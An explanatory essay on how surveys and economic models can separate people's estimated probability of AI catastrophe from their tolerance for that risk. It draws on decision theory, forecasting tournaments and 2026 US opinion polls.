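# Separating Beliefs About AI Catastrophe from Willingness to Accept the Risk

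## Why an answer about AI speed has two possible explanations

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring large benefits, such as faster economic growth and better medicine, but many researchers warn that it also carries some risk of a disaster as large as human extinction. Pollsters and social scientists study disagreement about how fast AI should develop by asking people whether companies should speed up, slow down or stop. Someone may favour speed because they think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or because they consider the benefits worth the risk even though they think a catastrophe is quite possible.

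The optimist and the gambler give the same answer to the survey, but they may react differently to news that AI systems are more dangerous than people had supposed. The news gives the optimist a reason to change their answer, while the gambler, who had already accepted a sizeable risk, may not change theirs. A government trying to learn what its citizens want has to know which kind of respondent it is hearing from.

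A person's catastrophe probability (p), informally called P(doom), is the chance they give to AI causing a stated disaster by a stated date. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean something milder, so a P(doom) figure means little until its author defines the term. The tolerance threshold (p*) is the highest catastrophe probability at which the person would still accept the AI development described. Their answer to a survey question about speeding, slowing or stopping AI is their stated tolerance, which depends on both p and p* and so doesn't measure either one separately.

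### The threshold formula

Economists usually model a risky choice by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it. They then assume that the person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average over outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let U0 be the utility of a world without advanced AI (including whatever other dangers that world holds), U1 the utility of a world in which AI goes well, and UD the utility of the catastrophe. Suppose the person ranks U1 above U0 and U0 above UD. Going ahead yields U1 with probability 1 − p and UD with probability p, so the person accepts when

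(1 − p) × U1 + p × UD ≥ U0.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (U1 − UD) ≤ U1 − U0, and dividing by U1 − UD gives the rule:

accept when p ≤ p*, where p* = (U1 − U0) / (U1 − UD).

The top of the fraction is what the person stands to gain, and the bottom is the distance from the best outcome to the worst, which equals that gain plus the loss from U0 down to UD. A threshold of 50% means the person gives gain and loss equal weight. At 20% the loss weighs four times as much as the gain, and at 2% it weighs 49 times as much. Someone who sees no gain in AI has a threshold of zero and refuses any risk.

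When a respondent accepts, an analyst who trusts this model learns that p is no higher than p*. When a respondent refuses, the analyst learns that p is higher. Either way there is one inequality and two unknowns. (Where slow development is risky too, the p that matters is the extra risk of going fast.)

Suppose 60% of people in a poll favour going ahead. Everybody might have a risk threshold of 5%, with 60% of people putting the probability of catastrophe below it. Alternatively, everybody might put the probability at 5%, and 60% might have a threshold above that. Both populations would produce the same poll result. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because even unlimited data of this type could not distinguish one explanation from the other.

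### Ana and Ben

In a hypothetical poll, Ana thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely (p = 0.1%) and is cautious about risk (p* = 2%). Ben thinks it is a hundred times more likely (p = 10%) but tolerates much more risk (p* = 20%). Both accept the risk because each one's p is below their p*, so the pollster records both as in favour.

Now suppose both read the same report and come to believe that p is 5%. Ana reverses her position because 5% is above her threshold. Ben keeps his position and feels better about it than before, because his estimate has halved.

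News about AI's benefits could instead change Ben's mind and not Ana's. Suppose the benefits turn out to be a third of what each had expected, while their estimates of the danger stay the same. Ana's threshold falls to about 0.7%, still above her 0.1% estimate, while Ben's falls to about 7.7%, below his 10% estimate. A campaigner could not have known from their original answers that Ana would respond to evidence about danger and Ben to lower benefits.

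### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Social choice theorists, who study how a society should combine its members' preferences, have worried about such cases for decades. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) named the problem "spurious unanimity", meaning that people prefer the same option for different reasons.

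Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-modernising neighbour. One group of citizens hopes that the old way of life will disappear, and expects the bridge to end it. The rest treasure the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this should not influence an outside body deciding whether to pay for it. Such a body needs reasons rather than bare preferences, and the only reasons available are the citizens' own, which conflict. The body need not refuse to pay, but the citizens' agreement doesn't settle whether it should.

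*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a duel as the corresponding case. Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, and either can back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each puts his own chance of winning at 85% or more. By the threshold formula, each man will accept up to a 1/6, or about 17%, chance of death, and each believes he faces 15% at most. But one of them must lose, so their chances of death must add up to 100%. At least one man is therefore badly wrong, and they both agree to fight only because of that error.

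Ana and Ben are a milder case than the duellists because they rank the three outcomes in the same order and differ only over how likely and how bad the worst one is. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that separates the two cases, which is whether everyone could still favour the option if they all held the same belief. No shared belief would make both gentlemen want to duel. Ana and Ben pass the test because they would both still favour the option at any shared p below 2%, although their agreement would not survive if they converged on 5%.

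This matters for collective decisions because combining people's answers can give a different result from combining their reasons. The 2004 duel paper requires society to follow unanimous indifference only between options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Its theorem says that this weaker condition holds exactly when society's probabilities and utilities are each a weighted combination of its members'. If Ana and Ben get equal weights in both combinations, their mean p is 5.05%. When each person's loss from catastrophe counts as 1, their averaged utilities give a threshold of 11.9%, which is above the mean p, so the two-person society goes ahead. When each person's gain from AI counts as 1 instead, the losses are 49 for Ana and 4 for Ben. The threshold then drops to 3.6%, below the mean p, and the society stops even though both members voted to go ahead. The theorem doesn't set the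 weights, so somebody has to decide how Ana's utilities compare with Ben's.

Shared beliefs are not a perfect guide either. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Anyone who draws a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, and so will say that the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd than even. An observer who hears both people say this can work out that both drew white, so the number is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the 2004 condition, which can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after pooling their private information. People who answer a poll have not pooled their information in this way.

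### Why choices alone cannot settle it

This problem also arises outside questions about AI. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argues that observed choices usually fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that an analyst can pick one only by adding assumptions or data.

One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three care only about their own money, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, each type has a different expectation about which offers a responder will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly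 half. A selfish proposer who expects responders to refuse low offers behaves just like a fair-minded one, much as Ana gives the same answer as Ben.

Conversely, a false assumption about people's beliefs can lead a researcher to a false conclusion about their values. Economists who study schooling have to assume something about what young people expect to earn from it. Manski shows that if a researcher assumes young people consider their own ability when forming these expectations, and they do not, the researcher may wrongly conclude from their choices that they do not care about earnings.

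Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people know the correct probabilities. That fixes p and leaves only preferences to estimate. Manski finds the assumption "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule, because ordinary people face the same patchy evidence that leads economists to disagree. The assumption is even harder to defend for AI, because there is no record of past AI extinctions from which to calculate the correct probability. An analyst would have to invent the number that respondents are assumed to know.

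Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. Early applications paired women's expectations about contraceptives with the methods they used, and young people's expectations of arrest with the crimes they committed. The reported probabilities only need to match what people believe, even if those beliefs are wrong. But even with data on both choices and expectations, the analyst still has to make untestable assumptions about how preferences vary across the population.

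### When the value of money depends on what happens

Economists have traditionally hoped to infer people's beliefs from their bets rather than from what they say. Someone who pays $10 for a ticket that returns $100 if an event occurs presumably gives the event at least a 10% chance. But the inference works only if money is worth the same to that person whether or not the event occurs. When its worth depends on the event, economists call this state-dependent utility, where a "state" is a way the world might turn out.

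Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, works through a case that goes back to letters between the decision theorists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann. A man lies paralysed and may or may not recover. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money means as much to her in either case, she must give recovery a 90% chance. If money would be worth three times as much to her with her husband well, the same indifference implies 75%, and if nine times as much, 50%. (The last two figures follow from Tsakas's equation and are not in the paper.)

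An expected-utility calculation multiplies each state's probability by the utility of what happens in that state, then adds the results. If one state's probability rises and its utilities shrink in the same proportion, while the other state's probability falls and its utilities grow to match, every choice stays the same. So even a complete record of everything the wife would ever choose can't determine what she believes. Savage knew this, and told Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

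Karni (2008) states in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that Savage's theory gives each event a single probability only by adopting the convention that utility does not vary with the state, and that no choice could refute this convention. Jacques Drèze began work on the problem in 1961. A later survey, *State-dependent utility and decision theory* (Drèze and Rustichini, 2000), confirms that where people cannot influence events, their choices do not identify their probabilities, and it suggests using hypothetical preferences instead.

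Catastrophe is close to the worst case for inferring beliefs from bets. A person who thinks it has a 10% chance, and expects money to be worth a tenth as much afterwards, will bet as if the chance were about 1%. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody can collect, so even a very worried person has no reason to bet on it.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, looked for a remedy with irreplaceable things such as life and health in mind. Their remedy adds preferences between gambles with stipulated probabilities. For example, a football fan who hasn't seen the weather forecast can say that he will go to the game only if the forecast gives less than a 10% chance of rain. This is in effect a tolerance threshold, and he can state it without revealing what he thinks the weather will do. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, argues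 that every complete solution must go beyond actual choices in some way like this.

Tsakas disagrees and offers a method that still uses bets. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a promising drug or a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no stake in which one he took. She can therefore bet honestly on whether he took the drug, both in the case where he recovers and in the case where he doesn't. Her belief about his recovery can then be calculated from those bets using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The method might work for smaller AI disasters but not for extinction, because it needs a bet that pays out if the bad outcome happens and someone alive to want the money.

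### What goes into a tolerance threshold

Even if a survey measured p* exactly, the number would combine how much the person values the benefits, how bad they think the catastrophe would be, and how averse they are to risk. Ana's 2% means that she weighs the loss 49 times as heavily as the gain. She may expect little from AI, she may count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, or she may feel that being much richer would not make her much happier.

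Economists call that last attitude the curvature of utility, the usual way to represent risk aversion in expected-utility theory. If each extra dollar matters much less than the one before, a large gain in income adds little utility, and the person will not risk much to get it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how far curvature alone can move the threshold. In the model, AI brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. If it does not, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and derives a cutoff of 1 minus the ratio of utility without AI to utility with it, which is the formula for p* with UD = 0. Curvature is measured by γ (gamma). At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same utility, and at higher values the utility of each extra dollar falls faster as income rises.

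| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from more than one in three at the top of the first column of results to less than one in fifty at the bottom. Jones assumes the same growth from AI in every row, and the same value for a year of life today, which he sets at six times a year's consumption.

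Once γ reaches 2, even infinite wealth adds little to utility. With γ at 2, today's annual utility in the model is 6 on a scale where death is 0 and unlimited consumption is 7, so a person would be risking 6 to gain 1. On those numbers alone, the threshold would be one in seven, or 14%. Ordinary growth would close part of the gap without AI, which lowers the threshold to the 7.1% in the table.

Jones points out that longer life is measured in the same units as the risk, years of life, so its value is not capped the way the value of extra money is. Cutting the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises the threshold at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29.0%. A respondent who associates AI with cures for cancer may therefore accept far more risk than one who associates it with economic growth, even if they are equally averse to risk and equally worried.

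Beliefs about the risk also affect the answer. In a simpler version of the model, with γ = 1, Jones lets society choose how long to run the AI. If each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the best choice is never to start, even though preferences are the same. Jones says these annual risks are made up, and all of the figures describe a planner in a model, so they are not evidence of what real people would tolerate. They do show that two people could agree completely about the danger and still have thresholds 18 times apart.

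### Data that could separate the two

Answers about speed alone cannot separate people's beliefs about catastrophe from their willingness to accept the risk, so researchers have to collect other information. The options differ in which of these two unknowns they measure. The invented examples of Ana and Ben show what each option would yield if people answered accurately.

| Added data | Result for Ana and Ben | What stays open |
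|---|---|---|
| Each person's own catastrophe probability | 0.1% and 10% | Their thresholds, beyond the fact that Ana's is at least 0.1% and Ben's at least 10% |
| The highest risk each would accept | 2% and 20% | Their own probabilities, beyond the fact that neither exceeds the threshold |
| Choices at probabilities stated in the question | At 5%, Ana refuses and Ben accepts | What either thinks the probability really is |
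| Own probabilities and trade-off choices from the same people | Both p and p* for each person | Which part of p* accounts for the difference |
| Answers before and after new information about the risk | Ana switches and Ben does not | How far the information moved their beliefs, unless the survey also asks |

Manski's remedy is to ask people for probabilities. If someone accepts the risk, their threshold is at least the p they report, and if they refuse, it is at most that p. Ben reports 10% and still says yes, so his answer can't be explained only by a belief that AI is safe. Ana's answer also sets a minimum for her threshold, but that minimum rules out almost no possible thresholds.

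Questions that state a probability follow Karni and Schmeidler's football fan example, and they work only if respondents accept the stated number. Suppose Ben reads that the risk is 25%, thinks this is exaggerated, and answers as though it were his usual 10%. He says yes, and the analyst concludes that his threshold is at least 25% when it is 20%. This is scenario adjustment, in which respondents replace the stated probability with the one they believe. Their answers then depend on p, which the question was designed to prevent.

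## Measuring how likely people think a catastrophe is

The probability of catastrophe (p) that people report depends heavily on how the question is asked. A usable question specifies the event, the date by which it must happen, any condition the respondent should assume (such as rapid progress in AI), and the format of the answer. Changing these details can shift the answers by a few percentage points or, in one experiment with the public, by a factor of more than half a million.

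### The event and the date

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to collect and improve predictions, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

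*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director, reports that experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the estimates were 20% and 9%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for the catastrophe.

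Some surveys ask about an even broader event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which could include futures where everyone is alive. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of AI researchers giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

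The date a question asks about can matter just as much. FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the question covered the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. That question also counted more outcomes, including the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, so the date doesn't explain all of the change. But a survey that stopped at 2100 would have made the sceptics look like optimists about AI, when many of them expected serious trouble later.

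Even two logically equivalent questions can get different answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers when machines would reach various abilities. Some questions gave a year and asked for the probability, and others gave a probability and asked for the year. A consistent forecaster's answers to both would fit the same probability curve. The researchers' answers differed with the framing on every prediction question, and the survey team averaged the results from the two framings.

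### Percentages against odds

FRI also put the tournament's extinction questions to a public sample of 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, compares the groups' median estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which were 2% for the public, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

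FRI then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of each disaster as "1 in X". The last column below shows ratios calculated from FRI's medians.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
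|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

FRI changed both the format and the list of examples, so the result doesn't show how much using odds alone would have changed the answers. The examples clearly had some effect. Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people just chose the lowest number left on the list. They may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have chosen that number to mean "as unlikely as anything here". If they meant the latter, "2%" could have meant the same thing when people answered in percentages.

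Research on risk communication gives a partial reason to expect a shift in this direction. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as 5% than as 1 in 20. People might therefore give a higher percentage to express the same amount of worry. But that evidence comes from showing people numbers, not from asking them to produce one, and the effect would have to be extraordinarily large to account for a factor of 600,000.

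The answer format also changes what an analyst concludes about risk tolerance. Suppose a woman opposes going ahead with AI and gives the median answer for her format. If that answer is 2%, her opposition implies that she weighs the loss more than 49 times as heavily as the gain, which is cautious, though plenty of people might feel that way about extinction. If it is 1 in 30 million, her opposition implies that she weighs the loss about 30 million times as heavily. A supporter who answers 2% is willing to accept at least a 2% risk, but an answer of 1 in 30 million shows almost nothing about how much risk a supporter would accept.

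Examples can raise estimates as well as lower them, and the lower estimates are not necessarily the accurate ones. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, closer to the real figure of around 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but it illustrates how researchers can compare formats using rare events whose frequency they already know. Extinction has no known frequency to compare against. As of that interview, FRI had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew how far their percentages would fall.

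Experts' answers also vary widely. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

### The American public in 2023

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked US adults in early June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It recruited 2,407 respondents through the online platform Prolific and used a statistical model to adjust their answers to match the US population by age, income, education, party and other characteristics. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. It estimated that about 13% of US adults would answer exactly zero.

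This distribution is so lopsided that no single figure describes the public well. Earlier surveys found the same shape. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes several that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on human extinction within 50 years. The medians were between 0.00001% and 1%, but the means were between 11% and 18% because a minority put the chance of extinction at 50% or higher. For a decision about AI, the average p matters less than the number of people whose p exceeds their own threshold, and neither the median nor the mean shows that number.

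Rethink Priorities had also asked about extinction in an earlier survey, using verbal answers instead of percentages. It estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction "not at all likely". In June, half the population gave extinction a probability of 15% or more. If views had not changed between the surveys, at least 16% of Americans (66 plus 50, minus 100) would both call extinction "not at all likely" and give it a probability of 15% or more. People's reported worry about AI in daily life had barely moved since April, so a sudden change in views probably doesn't explain the difference.

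Public figures do this as well. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and extinction and put the chance at about 15%. Survey designers can make the mismatch worse. In a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley, which *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also discusses, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance".

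The 15% median is also far above the 2% that the graduates FRI surveyed gave, also in percentages, to what sounds like the same question. FRI surveyed a more educated group, partly outside the US, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, so the two results are not evidence that the public's fear rose sevenfold in a year.

### Risk at two speeds

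All of these questions measure a single overall probability of catastrophe, but a choice about how fast to develop AI depends on how much speed changes the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% whether AI develops quickly or slowly has a high P(doom) but no safety reason to slow down. Someone who puts it at 1% under slow progress and 6% under fast progress does have a safety reason to slow down, despite a much lower P(doom).

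The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about the two speeds separately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel as a way to turn bold claims about AI into precise forecasts. FRI regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists read a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For each scenario, they gave the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians, shown here with a calculation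 in the last column.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Extra value the fast future would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8.9% |

To get the last column, set the utility of the catastrophe at zero. Let UF be the utility of a fast future that goes well and US the utility of a slow one that goes well. By 2100 the fast future has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the slow one has 98%, so fast is the better choice when

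0.90 × UF ≥ 0.98 × US, or UF / US ≥ 0.98 / 0.90 ≈ 1.09.

The fast future must therefore be worth about 9% more than the slow one. If the slow future replaces no AI in the threshold formula, the extra risk is 0.08 / 0.98, or 8.2%. If Ana and Ben both believed the experts' medians and applied their usual thresholds of 2% and 20% to this choice, Ana would choose the slow future and Ben would choose the fast one.

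In Jones's model, a 9% gain in utility can require a much larger rise in income. A year of life at today's living standards is worth 6, and if the slow future keeps those standards, the fast one has to reach 6.53. Incomes would have to rise by 70% if the curvature of utility (γ) is 1, and slightly more than double if it is 2. If γ is 3, no income is enough, because utility can never exceed 6.5.

Valuing the catastrophe at zero is a harsh assumption, since up to nine-tenths of humanity could survive it. If the world afterwards is worth half as much as the slow future, the fast one needs to be only 4.4% better. Fast AI might also make other disasters rarer, which would lower the requirement further, but the experts' answers give little sign of it. The median expert attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI under slow progress. Since AI's share is 2%, that suggests a total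 of around 7%. Under rapid progress the median total is 15%, so the gap in total risk is about 8 points, the same as the gap in AI risk. (Medians don't divide neatly, so this is only a rough check.)

The panel's next wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow progress. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together would kill 500,000 people in 2050 instead of 1.65 million. Economic growth in advanced economies would reach 5% a year by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with about 2% recently. But forecasts of global life satisfaction stay around 5.5 on a ten-point scale in most scenarios.

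Whether this amounts to a 9% gain depends on what a person values. Ten extra years on top of 85 is a gain of about 12%, so someone who judges a society by how long its people live might accept the risk, but someone who judges it by how satisfied its people are would see almost no gain and refuse.

### Forecasting fast progress and choosing it

The panelists estimated how likely a catastrophe is if rapid progress happens, so the increase from 2% to 10% doesn't measure the danger a government would add by letting AI develop quickly. Rapid progress would itself be evidence about what kind of world this is, and some of the extra risk may come from features of that world, whatever anyone decides about speed.

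An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, progress is rapid nine times out of ten, and the risk of catastrophe is 11% at any speed. If it is hard, progress is rapid one time in ten, and the risk is 1% at any speed. Someone who learns that progress was rapid should be 90% confident that AI is easy to build, and should put the risk at 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%. After slow progress, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. These are exactly the experts' medians, even though slowing down does not reduce the risk in this example.

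The panelists probably did have more than this in mind. Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) staff found in the panelists' written explanations that both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress raises risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. That is a real effect of speed, but the medians don't show how much of the gap it accounts for. FRI says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk.

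The scenarios also don't describe policies. As worded in 2025, they cover only what AI can do by 2030, not how widely people use it or what regulators allow. A government could choose slow progress and still get rapid progress because companies elsewhere carried on. Even the slow scenario assumes AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, argued that this assumed far too much progress. One of the panel's researchers replied that some panelists thought AI could already do this. If those panelists were right, the 2% applies to a future in which AI hardly improves from now on, and bringing that about would take a much stricter policy than most people mean by slowing down.

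Combining the two conditional answers into one overall p requires a probability for each scenario, which FRI also had trouble measuring. The panel's first wave asked what percentage of panelists would pick each scenario in 2030 as best matching reality. The average expert said 23% would pick the rapid one, and FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, since a forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario. After critics on the forum pointed this out, FRI changed the wording of its report.

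### How random error passes for a difference in values

Even if a survey gets the event, date, condition and format right, people will still be vague about their own p, and might write 5% one day and 10% the next. This random error cancels out in a large average, but not when a researcher uses p to explain why people differ in their tolerance for the risk.

Four hypothetical respondents with identical values rate their support for fast AI development from 0 to 100. Their support falls by 5 points for every percentage point of p, the probability they actually assign to an AI catastrophe. Each reports a p that is 4 percentage points too high or too low.

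| Respondent | True p | Reported p | Support for fast development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6% | 2% | 70 |
| Dev | 6% | 10% | 70 |
| Elif | 14% | 10% | 30 |
| Finn | 14% | 18% | 30 |

A researcher sees only the last two columns. In the best-fitting straight line through them, support falls by 2.5 points for each point of reported p, which is half the true rate. Reported p accounts for half of the variation in support, and the researcher is likely to attribute the other half to values. Dev and Elif look like the clearest evidence of this, since both report 10% but their support differs by 40 points. That whole difference comes from their real beliefs about the danger, but to the researcher, Dev seems to be a gambler and Elif seems cautious.

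Asking each person twice can help correct for errors in their answers. If the errors on the two occasions are independent, the two sets of answers in this example would have a correlation of 0.5, and dividing the measured 2.5 by 0.5 gives the true value of 5. The gap between the two questions has to be short enough that people haven't changed their minds, but long enough that they don't just repeat a number they remember.

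LEAP gives a rough idea of how stable forecasts about AI are, though on a different question. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, then answered again nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. AI changes a lot in nine months, so some of these panelists will have really changed their minds.

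The correction also assumes that the errors in p are unrelated to tolerance. A respondent who dislikes AI for other reasons might both exaggerate the danger and oppose fast development. Reported p would then seem to explain too much of the disagreement, and differences in values would look smaller than they are.

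## What public polls show about fear of AI and support for slowing it

Few opinion polls ask for a percentage chance of catastrophe. Most ask whether people are concerned about AI or see a risk in it, and many also ask whether its development should slow down. In 2026, large majorities of Americans reported fear, and most wanted a slower pace. Published totals rarely show whether the same people gave both answers, so the totals alone don't establish that people want to slow AI because they fear it.

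### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, a leading AI company, because he thought AI was dangerous, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together. Within days, Public First polled US adults for Politico, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an Ipsos poll from the following week. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, cover another poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the end of the month.

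| Poll of US adults | Danger | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 people | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 48% would pause, 31% would continue |
| Ipsos, four days to 20 September, 1,277 people | 73% say AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 55% say slowing AI would be good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 people | About 80% call it highly important that the government keep AI under human control | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
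| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 30% would stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI, 47% would slow down |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* recorded growing worry in the same month.

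The poll questions about danger don't cleanly measure how likely respondents think catastrophe is (p). In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) point out that people who say they are "concerned" about AI ending the human race may mean that they think it is likely (a higher p), that they think it would be terrible (which lowers their tolerance threshold, p*), or just that they feel anxious. A count of concerned people therefore mixes p with p*, which a study of risk tolerance has to separate.

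Public First asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development to reduce risks, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Someone who sees no danger but is content with today's AI could sensibly choose the pause.

People's answers about whether AI is developing "too fast" depend partly on how fast they think it is going, and also on the response options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, which looks almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure is 75%. The two polls are therefore poor evidence of whether opinion changed in the seven months between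 them.

### What two totals show about their overlap

A cross-tabulation would show how many people at each level of perceived danger want each pace of AI development, but Anadolu Agency breaks Public First's answers down by 2024 vote instead. The totals alone only limit how many people could both see AI as dangerous and want to slow it. That share can't be larger than the smaller of the two percentages, and it must be at least the amount by which their sum exceeds 100%.

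In the Public First poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, a little less than the "two-thirds" in news reports. The 63% who saw at least a moderate risk and the 48% who favoured a pause add up to 111%, so at least 11% of people, and at most 48%, must be in both groups. The table below shows calculations for these two extremes and for the case where the answers are unrelated.

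| Group | Smallest overlap | Unrelated answers | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees at least a moderate risk and favours a pause | 11% | 30% | 48% |
| Sees at least a moderate risk, does not choose a pause | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Does not report such a risk, favours a pause | 37% | 18% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 19% | 37% |

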